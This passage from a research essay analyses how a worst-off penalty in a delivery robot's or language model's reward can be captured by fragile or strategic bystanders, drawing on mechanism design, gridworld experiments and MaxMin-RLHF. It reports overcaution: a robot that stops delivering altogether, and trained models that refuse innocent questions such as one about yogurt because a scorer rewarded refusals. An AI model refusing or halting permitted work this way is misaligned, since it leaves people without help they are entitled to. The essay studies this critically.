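Suppose the tenth student is now Ivy, who never uses the common room. She loses 2 points if the robot takes route A, the bedroom corridor, and nothing if it takes route B. The other nine each lose 1 point on A and 4 on B. The delivery is still worth 10 and the robot subtracts twice the largest loss, so it scores A at 6 and B at 2, and takes A.

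One afternoon Ivy covers her floor with a domino run. The rattle of the trolley would knock it over and truly upset her, so she would now lose 6 points on A. That makes A worth −2, so the robot takes B. The dominoes stay up and Ivy loses nothing, but the other nine together lose 27 more points than they would have on A.

| Ivy's loss if the robot takes A | Largest loss, A and B | Worst-off choice | Ivy actually loses | Total loss, A and B | Choice under the sum | Ivy actually loses |
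|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clear floor) | 2 and 4 | A | 2 | 11 and 36 | A | 2 |
| 6 (dominoes) | 6 and 4 | B | 0 | 15 and 36 | A | 6 |
| 28 | 28 and 4 | B | 0 | 37 and 36 | B | 0 |

Under the sum rule, the robot still takes A, and the dominoes make Ivy lose 6 points instead of 2. To change the robot's choice, she would have to arrange a loss of more than 27 points, while under the worst-off rule any loss above 4 is enough.

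Ivy can also make herself more fragile than necessary without freezing the robot. Making Dana more sensitive to all noise eventually froze it, but Ivy is fragile only on A, so B is still worth 2 even if her loss on A is 600. Once that loss exceeds 5, she is safe even on evenings when the common room is closed, because the robot then stays in the kitchen instead of passing her door.

### Commitment

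*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why this kind of move works. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. The truth is easier to prove than a lie, so Schelling advises him to "make it true". The buyer could move his business further from the house until it is worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale, and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

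The dominoes are like the bet because Ivy suffers the loss only if the robot does what she wants to prevent. Giving up headphones is more like moving the business, since Fay also has to live with every other noise in the building. Creating a vulnerability is worthwhile only if its everyday burden is smaller than the disturbance it prevents, which is 2 points for Ivy.

Schelling also says that the other side must know about such a commitment and that it must be hard to undo. If the robot never looks into Ivy's room, it takes A and she loses 6. And if Ivy could sweep up the dominoes when she heard the trolley, a robot that predicted this would keep to the corridor.

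People can also make their own needs more urgent on purpose. Schelling borrows the term "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of an agency that spends its annual budget early so that its request for more money becomes too urgent to refuse.

The economist James Buchanan looked at the problem from the helper's side in a 1975 essay, republished as *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2025). A Samaritan helps someone in need, and the prospect of help gives that person a reason not to help herself. In the active version of the dilemma, the Samaritan does best by helping no matter what the other person does. In the passive version, he prefers to help only if she doesn't help herself.

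The robot's situation is similar to the passive version, since it prefers route A if Ivy's floor is clear and route B if it isn't. If she and the robot chose at the same time, a clear floor with route A would be stable, because neither could gain by changing alone. Dominoes with route B would be stable for the same reason, and Ivy gets this outcome, which she prefers, by setting up the dominoes before the robot chooses.

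*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* objects that this is not a dilemma, because if the Samaritan is altruistic enough, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Route B is also Pareto-efficient, even counting the other nine students, because going back to A would hurt Ivy. But Pareto efficiency ignores the size of gains and losses, so an outcome can be efficient even when nine people lose 27 points to save one person 2.

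### Paying people to be fragile

Strategyproofness is defined in terms of false reports, but it also covers Ivy's dominoes. Suppose she builds the domino run and truthfully reports a loss of 6 on A, and a strategyproof rule chooses B. She could also get B by falsely reporting 6 with a clear floor, and strategyproofness means that lie can't benefit her. Building the run gets her B with losses at least as large, so it can't benefit her either.

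So it matters how a designer gets honest reports. Checking every claim under the worst-off penalty stops people from lying about their vulnerability, but they can still make themselves vulnerable on purpose, as with the dominoes. A rule that gives nobody a reason to lie would stop both, though it may protect the worst-off person poorly.

Economists study this as a question about investment, meaning anything people do beforehand that changes what an outcome is worth to them. In *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015) prove that a rule that chooses the outcome with the highest total welfare leads people to invest efficiently if and only if it is strategyproof. If the rule falls somewhat short of strategyproofness, the investments fall short of efficiency to a corresponding degree.

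The standard example is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which maximizes total welfare and charges each person for the loss her report causes everyone else. Suppose one point is worth $1. If Ivy's report moved the robot from A to B, she would owe $27, the other students' extra loss. She would rather lose 2 points than pay that, so she would leave her floor clear. If earplugs cost $1 and blocked the noise completely, she would buy them, and the total loss would be 10.

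Under the worst-off penalty, she would not choose the earplugs. They would leave her with a loss of $1, while the dominoes leave her with no loss and the building with a total loss of 36. The penalty therefore rewards her for making herself harder to protect, even though she could have protected herself cheaply.

Adding payments to the worst-off penalty fixes only part of this problem. With the earlier charges of $2.50 for route B and $7.50 for the kitchen, Dana can't gain by becoming more sensitive to all noise. But if $3 earplugs would cut her loss on route A from 8 to 3.2, she would still do better by not buying them. With the earplugs, she would lose $6.20 on route A, including their price. Without them, she would pay $2.50 and lose 3 on route B, for a total of $5.50. Everyone's combined loss would then be 39, compared with 15.2 if she bought them. Under VCG she would buy them, because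 without them she would lose 8.

Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment*, prove a general result behind this. A truthful rule with payments aligns a person's investments with total welfare only if, apart from special cases such as ties, it exactly maximizes welfare over some set of outcomes. In one of their examples, a rule packs the most valuable load that fits in a limited space, but packs a single item alone if that item makes up at least 99% of the total value. The owner of a nearly worthless item that is already packed at no charge spends 200 to raise its value to just over 200. She gains slightly, but the rule then removes someone else's item worth 1. The rule always achieves at least 99% of the possible value when values are fixed, but almost all of the net welfare can disappear once people can invest.

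These theorems assume that people can pay, and they define success as total welfare, a goal that a designer who chose a worst-off penalty has already rejected. They are still a warning that a rule affects how fragile people become as well as what they report.

### Two fragile bystanders with opposite demands

Jack is one of the nine. He spends his evenings in the common room, so Ivy's dominoes raise his loss from 1 to 4. He responds by building a card tower there that the trolley would topple, which raises his loss on B to 6. Both routes are now worth −2, so the robot stays in the kitchen.

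If Ivy had arranged a smaller loss, she and Jack might have bid against each other. With a loss of 4.5 for her on A, that route would be worth 1. Jack could then arrange a loss of 4.75 on B, making it worth 0.5, and the robot would return to the corridor and knock over her dominoes. Ivy would respond by arranging a larger loss on A. The bidding ends once both losses pass 5, because neither route is then worth taking. If she expects all this, she starts above 5, and Jack can no longer send the robot back to A, though he can still stop it altogether.

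Schelling describes a similar deadlock between bargainers who negotiate by letter. Each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and if the offers are incompatible there is no sale. Both lose when that happens, so each has a reason to hold back. Ivy and Jack have no such reason, since neither loses anything while the robot stands idle. Only the student waiting for dinner is worse off, and the penalty doesn't count her because the robot works for her.

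With a summed penalty, vulnerabilities that push the robot toward opposite choices largely cancel out. Even if Ivy and Jack both arranged losses of 28, the total would be 37 on A and 60 on B, so the robot would take A.

The deadlock can arise without anyone scheming. Suppose each student has a 1% chance of an illness that makes route A cost her more than 5 points, and a separate 1% chance of one that does the same for route B. The chance that a building has at least one case of each is about 40% with 100 students and about 90% with 300. In such a building, a robot that knows about these illnesses would not deliver by either route.

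### Innocent people whom others put in the way

Suppose instead that Ivy helps assign rooms and gives a vacant one on the corridor to Dana, who knows nothing about the robot. Dana still loses 8 on A and 3 on B because of her migraines. Route A is now worth −6, so the robot takes B, and Ivy saves 2 points without using any dominoes. If the penalty were the sum of everyone's losses, she would need six people like Dana to change the route.

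Arguments from responsibility don't help here. They would justify discounting Ivy's dominoes, because she chose that loss, but Dana chose neither her migraines nor the scheme. If the robot ignored Dana's loss because somebody had arranged it, Dana would suffer 8 points for what Ivy did. Strategyproofness doesn't help either, because everyone reports truthfully and the person who gains isn't the fragile one.

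Ivy is also harder to deter. She loses 6 points instead of 2 if the robot ignores her dominoes, but if it ignores Dana, Ivy loses the same 2 points as before, so she loses nothing by trying.

Schelling notes in a footnote that a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's friends or relatives, so a law that immediately confined them all might make kidnapping unprofitable. He calls the idea "perhaps impractical", and it would harm anyone who was kidnapped anyway. Similarly, a robot that refused to protect people whom others had put in its path would endanger anyone who was put there anyway. The building's managers would do better to act against Ivy, for example by taking room assignments away from her, while the robot continues to protect Dana.

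### Adding bystanders

Ivy could also use a bystander that isn't a person, such as an old phone left in the corridor. The phone runs a program whose only goal is silence, and she sets its loss at 100 whenever it detects a trolley. If the robot's penalty covers every agent with a value function, as the published formula does, the phone determines the penalty on route A even if it understands nothing and can't suffer.

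A penalty based on the sum of losses can also be manipulated this way. Even if the designer limits each agent's loss to 8 points, four phones that lose points only when the robot takes route A are enough to make it take B. Under the worst-off rule, one such phone is enough, although extra copies have no further effect.

The closest theory concerns people who take part under several names. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, call a rule false-name-proof if everyone does best by reporting truthfully under a single identity. They studied rules for choosing one location on a line. Suppose three people live at 1, 2 and 3, and the rule picks the median, 2. The person at 1 can't gain by lying about where she lives, but if she registers twice more at 1 under false names, the reported locations become 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median moves to 1.

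They prove that every deterministic rule that is false-name-proof and efficient and ignores names works the same way. The designer fixes a point in advance. The rule picks that point if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise picks the report nearest to it. The number of people who live in a place makes no difference, because anyone could inflate it with false names.

A designer who wants to minimize the largest distance gives up less under this restriction than one who wants to minimize the total distance. The leftmost rule from the vacuum cleaner example fits the description, so it withstands false names and keeps its guarantee. Todo and colleagues show that Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery is also false-name-proof. But with one person at 0 and nine at 10, the leftmost rule gives a total distance of 90, while the median gives 10.

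The results are much worse when people can't be arranged on a line. Todo and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Vincent Conitzer that, in essence, a voting rule that withstands false names can respond to voters only when they all prefer the same one of two randomly chosen options. Ivy prefers B and the other nine prefer A, so such a rule would have to ignore all ten.

False names also defeat the VCG charge. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) proves that several standard truthful rules for sharing the cost of a service, including VCG, are open to this manipulation. In the corridor, Ivy could register two invented students who each claim to lose 28 points on A and nothing on B. The total is then 67 on A and 36 on B, so the robot takes B. Neither invented student owes anything, because removing just one of them leaves 39 on A and the robot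 still takes B.

One defense is to check who is real. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes checking only some sets of reports, chosen by their content, and discarding some of them if the same person sent more than one. That would catch the invented students but not the phone, which really is a separate agent with the goal that Ivy gave it, just as a lie detector would not catch the dominoes. To exclude the phone, the designer has to decide which agents' losses matter at all. Counting only registered residents would work in a dormitory, but not for a robot that meets strangers.

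### Committing in advance to ignore it

A designer might respond to Ivy's commitment by committing the robot to use the sensitivities everyone had on September 1, and to count anything later as if it belonged to an ordinary student. If Ivy knows this, she expects the robot to take A no matter what is on her floor, so she would only lose 4 more points by setting up the dominoes.

Schelling recommends this defense but stresses that a person must commit before being threatened, because becoming stubborn afterward doesn't give the same protection. His example is police officers who carry numbered tickets that they can't erase. If an officer writes down the license number before speaking to the driver, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him.

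This may be easier for a robot than for a Samaritan. ProMarket, an economics publication, describes Buchanan's essay as partly about the "strategic courage" a Samaritan needs to refuse help when refusing hurts. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) discusses one of Buchanan's remedies, which was to set up institutions that keep the helper from being personally involved. A fixed reward function is such an institution as long as nobody changes it. If students expect the designer to change it after the first ruined domino run, it won't deter them.

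The cutoff date also has to fall before anyone knew about the robot. If the building announces in August that only sensitivities from before September will count, Ivy has a few weeks to acquire one.

The main fault of committing to ignore later changes is that it harms people who become ill afterwards. Suppose a student develops migraines in October and now loses as much as Dana. If the robot recognized the change, it would take B, where she loses 3 points. Because it has committed to ignoring the change, it takes A, and she loses 8 points at every delivery, even though she did nothing to influence the robot's choice.

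The commitment lowers the largest loss from 4 to 2 when it deters someone like Ivy, but raises it from 4 to 8 when it overlooks someone like the October student. On average, it therefore helps only if it deters more than two schemers for every innocent person it overlooks, and nobody has measured that ratio. A designer who also used maximin to choose between the two policies would reject the commitment, because 8 is the largest loss either policy can produce.

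The designer could make an exception for illness. This would protect the October student and still exclude Ivy's dominoes, but Ivy would then know which kind of vulnerability to create next. Someone who stops taking the tablets that prevent her migraines has a real illness and a medical record to prove it. The exception would also count Dana again, as it should, but that would restore Ivy's reason for giving her that room.

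## Experiments with artificial agents and language models

Ivy, Dana and their losses are invented, but parts of the mechanism appear in experiments. Researchers have trained software agents to consider bystanders and language models to please whichever group is least satisfied. None of these experiments combined a worst-off penalty with a fragile or strategic bystander.

### The considerate gridworlds

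Alamdari and colleagues built their gridworlds in 2021 and 2022. They trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state.

In the garden test, three agents walk separately from the same corner to an exit, and each loses a point per step. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. Only the first agent learns. It gives itself and the third agent a coefficient of 1, and its route depends on the coefficient it gives the second agent.

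| Coefficient for the gardener | What the first agent does | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crosses the garden | The gardener loses 20 |
| 1 | Walks around it | The first agent takes a longer path |
| 10 | Builds a fence | The first agent loses 50 and the third agent has to walk further |

The reward in this test was a weighted sum, so one bystander can steer an agent even without a maximin rule. If the third agent would otherwise cross the garden once, the fence saves the gardener 20 points, which can be worth 50 points to the first agent only if its coefficient for her is above 2.5. The first agent would face almost the same choice if the gardener lost 200 points at a coefficient of 1 instead of 20 points at a coefficient of 10, so an unusually sensitive gardener would also get the fence.

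Adding up everyone's losses limits the bystander's power once more people use the path. Suppose she loses 200 points if the first crossing ruins her flowers, and a fence adds four steps to everyone's walk. With 38 walkers, including the agent, the fence takes 50 + 4 × 38 = 202 points from them, so an agent that adds up losses doesn't build it. Under a worst-off rule, the agent would still build the fence, because no other bystander loses more than 4 points.

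In the factory test described earlier, two agents work at the same time and share one key. Their scores add up to −147 when the first agent leaves with the key, and to −58 when a little consideration for the second agent leads it to return the key on its way out. At a coefficient above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which swaps their scores but leaves the total at −58. Returning the key and waiting for it also give the same lowest score, so the sum, maximin and leximin all rank the two equally when they count both agents, and only the coefficient determines who waits. Alamdari and colleagues worked out by hand the coefficients at which the first agent's behavior changes.

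In another version, the second agent arrives after the first has left. At high coefficients, the first agent loses 12 points by carrying extra wood to the factory for the second. The second agent would have lost at most 12 points fetching the wood itself, so the pair's average score falls. Scaling up a bystander's losses has the same effect as raising the coefficient, so a bystander who exaggerated her losses could also get her wood carried.

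### What the gridworlds leave untested

Neither version of the paper reports a test of the worst-off formula in its main text.

The doll test described earlier comes closest, because it included the worst-case rule. The agent knew exactly what each of the others wanted. When each person has only one possible value function and all have the same coefficient, the worst-case and worst-off formulas both give the lowest value on the list, so the worst-off formula would have put the doll in the same place. But the six agents differed only in where they entered the room, so this test of maximin included no fragile bystander.

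The kitchen test did include a fragile bystander, a cook with an allergy who uses the kitchen next. Alamdari and colleagues compared three agents:

- An agent that considered only its own task left the kitchen contaminated, and the next cook could not work.
- An agent that imagined itself as the next cook took one extra step to clean, which was still not enough for someone with an allergy.
- An agent that considered the actual next cook took two extra steps to disinfect, and she could cook without delay.

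The fragile bystander had no rivals, so protecting her harmed nobody else and she could not capture the penalty. This test is evidence that an agent can learn to protect a fragile person with little loss in task performance, and any repair to the penalty should preserve that ability.

No bystander in these gridworlds acted strategically. In the factory test with simultaneous work, the second agent follows a hand-written list of priorities: key, hammer, wood, then wait. In the 2021 version of the sequential test, the second agent also learns, but it enters after the first has finished, so it can't make itself look needier while the first agent is still deciding.

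### Language models for the least satisfied group

Language models bring in many people with conflicting wishes, which the gridworlds mostly lack. In the method from *MaxMin-RLHF*, which trains a model for its least satisfied group, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

min over u of F_u(π) − β · (distance from the original model)

F_u(π) is the average reward that group u gives to the model's answers, and the second term keeps the model from changing too much. The objective is a level form. The paper argued that no single reward function can represent groups with different preferences, and that separate reward functions are not enough if the developer trains for the average.

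The usual statistical model for learning rewards from people's choices between answers assumes that someone picks the better answer 73% of the time if it is worth 1 point more to her and 95% if it is worth 3 points more. People who choose very consistently therefore seem to care a lot. A group could exaggerate in this way by choosing more consistently than its preferences warrant, and Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the objective rewards such lies.

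However, a group's choices show only the differences between its values for the answers. Adding 5 points to one group's value for every answer would fit its choices equally well, but it could lift the group out of last place, so that another group's values determine the objective. The developer has to set each group's zero point by some other convention, which helps determine who counts as worst off.

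Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe the method as the standard one for treating groups with different preferences fairly, but they found that it works poorly for small groups. They repeated one of the original experiments, in which a model completes film reviews for a majority that wants positive reviews and a minority that wants short ones. The model served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank, and the minority came near parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%.

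### Why a rare group may be ignored

This looks like the reverse of capture. A maximin rule should give a dissatisfied group full control, however small it is, but the rule depends on the developer's estimates, and a small group supplies little data for them. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the bound on the estimation error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons it provides. With the same total amount of data, the bound for a group with a 1% share is about 4.5 times as large as for one with a 20% share.

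The dormitory example shows two ways this can hurt someone. Suppose the robot has watched the nine ordinary students for months but has passed Dana's door only twice, when she was out. It has no sign that the noise bothers her, so the other nine students' losses set the penalty, and the robot takes route A, the bedroom corridor. Now suppose instead that the robot once saw her wince in the common room and concluded that she would lose 8 points on route B and 1 on route A. Her estimated loss now sets the penalty on route B, so the robot takes the corridor to spare her. Dana actually loses 8 points in both cases, even though she controls the robot's choice in the second.

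Mukherjee and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by learning part of the reward function from everyone's data. Their method finds traits the groups share, such as a liking for short answers, and uses each group's data only to work out how much weight that group gives each trait. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews and school math problems. For the math problems, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions, while the minority mostly wanted detailed, question-led explanations. The table shows the average score the minority gave the answers.

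| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared traits | Math, separate rewards | Math, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained by maximin on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. This comparison holds the objective fixed, so the minority's shortfall comes mostly from poor reward estimates, not from maximin itself. With a 1% share, the minority lost 0.218 points on reviews and 0.176 on math.

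In the math results, separate rewards did better with a 1% share than with 5%, and they beat the shared method at 15% and 20%. The shared method may have lost at those larger shares because borrowing from the majority stops helping once a group has enough data of its own. The 20% figure comes from one task with small models, and other tasks may have a different threshold.

Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated how much extra data a developer needs to identify the worst-off group. The amount grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly that group stands out from the next, so halving Δ multiplies the amount by 16. Their proof treats the worst-off group as the one least choosy about answers. This can't hold for every choice of zero points for the groups' rewards, because adding 5 points to one group's rewards can change who is worst off without making anyone more or less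 choosy. The calculation is better read as a warning that close cases need a lot of data.

How a developer handles uncertainty can also turn a neglected group into a dominant one. To be cautious, Mukherjee and colleagues subtract an allowance for error from the estimated rewards. The allowance is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group is lowest. Suppose the developer instead subtracted each group's own margin of error, and two groups each had an estimated satisfaction of 0.7. If the margin were 0.1 for the group with a 20% share and 0.45 for the group with a 1% share, their scores would be 0.6 and 0.25. The rare group would determine the objective only because the developer knew little about it.

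All the groups in these experiments were simulated. Formulas for length, sentiment and style produced their choices, and the developer knew who belonged to which group. A robot that meets one unusual person doesn't know which group she belongs to. If it pools her data with data from nine ordinary students, theirs will largely obscure hers.

### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

The "worst-off" in this literature can be something other than a group of people. *MPO* (2025) describes the max-min objective as prioritizing the worst-performing "reward dimension", which could be a quality such as helpfulness. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) apply the idea to mixtures of such qualities. They trained a single language model to follow instructions like "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and used an adversary to choose which mixtures to train it on.

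Each round of training has two steps:

- The adversary draws a few mixtures from its current distribution, scores the model's answers to them, and shifts the distribution toward the mixtures that scored badly.
- The model then trains on prompts with mixtures drawn from the new distribution.

Lee and colleagues use a simple example to explain why they did not use a fixed distribution. If 10% of mixtures are hard to serve, a change that raises the score by 1 on the other 90% and lowers it by 1 on the hard ones raises the average by 0.8. A model trained for the average therefore makes the change, but a model trained for the worst case does not.

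An unrestricted adversary would put all its weight on the single worst mixture, much as a worst-off penalty can depend entirely on one bystander. Improvements on other mixtures would then not count in training, and the training target would change abruptly whenever a different mixture became the worst. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues limit how concentrated the adversary's distribution can become. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per quality and becomes narrower as the parameters grow, and cap each parameter at 100. With two qualities, the narrowest distribution around a 50–50 mixture has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

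The cap makes the objective slightly less protective. With M qualities and a cap of c, the lowest average the adversary can reach is above the true worst score by at most about L · √(M/(c + 1)), where L is the maximum rate at which the score can change as the mixture changes. For two qualities, this bound is about 0.14L with a cap of 100 and 0.43L with a cap of 10.

This bound depends on similar mixtures having similar scores, so that practice near the worst mixture also helps with the worst mixture. People are not arranged so that neighbors are alike. The student in the room next to Dana's may not mind noise at all, so spreading some of the penalty's weight to that student would not protect Dana in the same way.

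Lee and colleagues tested their method with LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, and recorded each method's score on its worst mixture. When harmlessness conflicted with helpfulness, their method scored 0.760 and the best alternative 0.407. When humor conflicted with helpfulness, the scores were 1.084 and 0.665. In both cases, their method also had the highest average score across all mixtures. On a summarization task, it ranked fourth of five on the worst mixture. The two qualities in that task, brevity and faithfulness to the source, hardly conflicted, so the adversary had little to exploit.

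The worst score and the average improved together, which is encouraging but no reason to expect the same with the robot. The language model can give a cautious answer to one user and a detailed answer to another, whereas the robot has to choose one route for the whole building, so any change it makes for Dana also affects the other nine students.

The experiment also excludes fragility by design, because the weights in a mixture always add up to 100%. A user can care more about humor than about helpfulness, but she can't care ten times as much as everyone else about both. The hardest mixtures to satisfy were compromises near the middle, and users who wanted only one quality were easier to satisfy. The adversary also compares answers mostly by their rank within a batch, so qualities with larger raw scores don't dominate its choice of mixtures.

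One side result does resemble freezing. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The software that scored harmlessness during training rewarded these refusals, but a different scorer that Lee and colleagues had kept out of training penalized them. Every method they compared had this problem, so maximin was not the cause. An oversensitive scorer can evidently make refusal the best policy even under a weighted sum.

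### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the dormitory case directly. One agent delivers dinner by route A, by route B or not at all. Each of 9 or 99 ordinary students loses 1 point on A and 4 on B, and the researchers vary the behavior and sensitivity of one additional student. Unlike the successors in the gridworlds, this student has to be able to act before the agent chooses.

The researchers would first have to make the rules comparable. If the last student is ordinary too, subtracting twice the largest loss and subtracting twice the average loss give the same scores, 8 for route A and 2 for route B. Any difference that appears later then comes from her. Multiplying Dana's losses of 8 and 3 by k, as before, gives these predictions:

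| Penalty | Students | k at which the agent switches to B | k at which it stops delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the largest loss | 10 or 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Twice the average loss | 10 | never | 5.1 |
| Twice the average loss | 100 | never | 50.1 |

With ten students, one very fragile person can stop either agent from acting, but under the worst-off rule that person needs to be only about a third as sensitive. The difference becomes large in the bigger building. A trained agent's results might also differ from these figures, because it has to learn about a rare, severe loss from limited experience.

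The last student would take a different role in each set of runs:

- Fragile: her losses are real, and she does nothing to influence the agent.
- Exaggerating: her true k is 0.25, and she chooses which k to report.
- Acting: the agent infers her k from her behavior, and she can leave her room at a price to look more sensitive.
- Creating a vulnerability: before each delivery she can pay to make herself lose more on one route.
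- Opposed: a second student has the same options and prefers the other route.

In the strategic runs, the bystander would repeat the game many times and try to reduce her own true losses. Learning to do this may be harder than the theorems suggest. If her true k is 0.25, small exaggerations achieve nothing, because the agent changes its route only when she reports more than twice her real losses. If she tried slightly larger lies one at a time, she could give up before reaching that point. The researchers should therefore also compute her best strategy by exhaustive search, to check whether the agent resists manipulation or she just failed to learn how to manipulate it.

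Experimenters could detect capture by slightly changing each of the other students' losses and checking whether the penalty changes. To detect steering and freezing, they would count how often the agent chooses differently than it does in a building where the last student is ordinary. They should also record the number of dinners delivered, every student's true loss, and how much the last student gains from her strategy after subtracting any loss it causes her.

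The runs with a truly fragile student are equally important, because an agent that ignored everyone would be impossible to manipulate. A low rate of capture is therefore good only if the largest loss to a fragile student also stays low.

A version with language models could start from the two groups in the film review test. In half the runs, the minority would label answers honestly, and in the other half it would choose as if any answer lacking its favorite quality were worthless. The researchers would compare the minority's true satisfaction under honest and strategic labeling as its share varied from 1% to 20%. Estimation error might hide both the lie and the group's real preferences at 1%, while at 20% the model may represent the group well enough for the lie to work. If human participants replaced the formulas, the researchers could pay them according to how well the finished model's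 answers suit them, which would give them a real reason to exaggerate.

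## Surveys and experiments on what people think the worst-off are owed

An agent that follows a worst-off penalty perfectly may still do things that the people around it would call unfair. Since the late 1970s, researchers have asked people how far they would go to help whoever is worst off. They asked about fruit, medical equipment and income rather than the side effects of robots, so the answers apply to the dormitory only by analogy.

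### Vitamins from grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked young Israelis to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for its vitamin F. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Each respondent picked one of five divisions, and the form stated how much vitamin F each man would receive.

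Avocados are useless to Jones, so the question is how to divide the grapefruit. Giving Jones all 12 grapefruit produces the largest total, with 1,200 milligrams of the vitamin for him and 600 for Smith. Maximin gives Jones eight and Smith four, so each gets 800 milligrams. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then asked new respondents the same question, except that Smith now absorbed the vitamin less well.

| Smith's vitamin per fruit | Respondents | Grapefruit under maximin | Vitamin for each man | Chose maximin | Chose the largest total |
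|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 163 | Jones 8, Smith 4 | 800 mg | 82% | 2% |
| 20 mg | 146 | Jones 4, Smith 8 | 400 mg | 82% | 3% |
| 9.1 mg | 52 | Jones 2, Smith 10 | 200 mg | 38% | 12% |

Maximin was still the most popular answer in the last row, but the other 62% of respondents gave Jones at least six grapefruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected people to abandon maximin altogether if Smith's metabolism got even worse, because the rule would keep cutting Jones's share even though nothing about Jones had changed.

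The drop in support makes sense given how much Jones gives up. Compared with the distribution with the largest total, maximin takes 2 milligrams from Jones for each milligram Smith gains in the first row, 5 in the second and 11 in the third. Most respondents accepted a rate of 5 to 1, but not 11 to 1.

In the dormitory example, the nine other students lose a total of 5.4 points for every point that route B, through the common room, saves Dana. With 99 other students, they would lose 59.4. People who judged noise the way these respondents judged vitamins might therefore send the robot through the common room in the small building and through the corridor in the large one. Under a worst-off penalty, the robot takes the common room in both. But each of the other students loses 3 points, and people may mind many small losses less than one large loss to Jones.

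Smith also differs from Dana in that he gains little from help, so a rule that maximizes total benefit gives him less. Dana is easily hurt, so even a rule that adds up losses protects her more as she becomes more sensitive. The fruit question is therefore better evidence about people who benefit little from help than about fragile people.

### Tastes, mistaken beliefs and identical numbers

In another version, Jones and Smith differed in taste. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. The numbers have the same ratio as in the first vitamin question, but only 28% of 122 respondents chose the maximin division, and 35% gave Jones all the grapefruit. When Smith would pay only $0.20, support for maximin fell to 6% of 102 respondents, compared with 82% in the matching vitamin question, and 47% gave Jones all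 the grapefruit.

So most respondents were willing to make up for Smith's poor metabolism but not for his weak liking for fruit. Some of the gap may come from the mention of prices, which could have made people think of a sale, where the fruit goes to whoever will pay more. The question also left out how either man acquired his tastes, so it can't show whether people would treat the student who taught herself to need saffron differently from the one who grew up in a silent house.

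Yaari and Bar-Hillel also asked about beliefs, which matter when a bystander sincerely but wrongly thinks that the robot harms her. A student might believe, for example, that its wireless signal gives her headaches. In the fruit question about beliefs, Jones and Smith differed only in their beliefs about how much vitamin the fruit contained, and nobody knew the truth. Of 145 respondents, 51% equalized the amounts that the two men thought they were getting, while 34% ignored the beliefs and gave each man half of everything. In the original vitamin question, only 8% had divided everything in half.

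In a question about an inheritance, 62 respondents divided a $1,000 estate between two brothers, one sure it was worth $1,200 and the other sure it was worth $800. Of the respondents, 52% gave each brother $500. The other 48% gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would think he had received half.

The last fruit question poses the biggest problem for any penalty that a designer calculates from value functions. Grapefruit now contained only vitamin F and avocados only vitamin G. Smith needed G, while Jones needed F plus half as much G to absorb it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel chose these details so that the two men could end up with the same pairs of benefits as in the original question. But only 37% of 110 respondents chose the equal outcome, compared with 82% for the original question, and 38% chose the largest total, compared with 2%.

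Both questions concerned medical needs, and a rule based only on how much each person benefits would have to give both the same answer. (The form mistakenly left out one of the original five options, but only 8% had chosen it the first time.) People evidently cared about something that the benefit numbers did not include. In the robot's case, that could be whose room the corridor runs past or who was there first.

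Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, aged 18 to 23. The question came at the end of their entrance examination, and they had five minutes to answer it. Many probably thought it counted toward their result, and equal amounts of vitamin look like the solution to a puzzle. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel got very similar answers from relaxed lecture audiences and from professional economists.

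### One disadvantaged person against a growing number of others

Gaertner and Jungeilges (1999), in *Evaluation via Extended Orderings*, varied how many better-off people would benefit if the worst-off person were not helped. In one of their situations, a small society can pay either for training that would make a person with a severe disability less dependent on others or for a gifted child's education. The person with the disability is worse off than the child under either choice. Respondents chose, then answered again with two gifted children, then three, then four.

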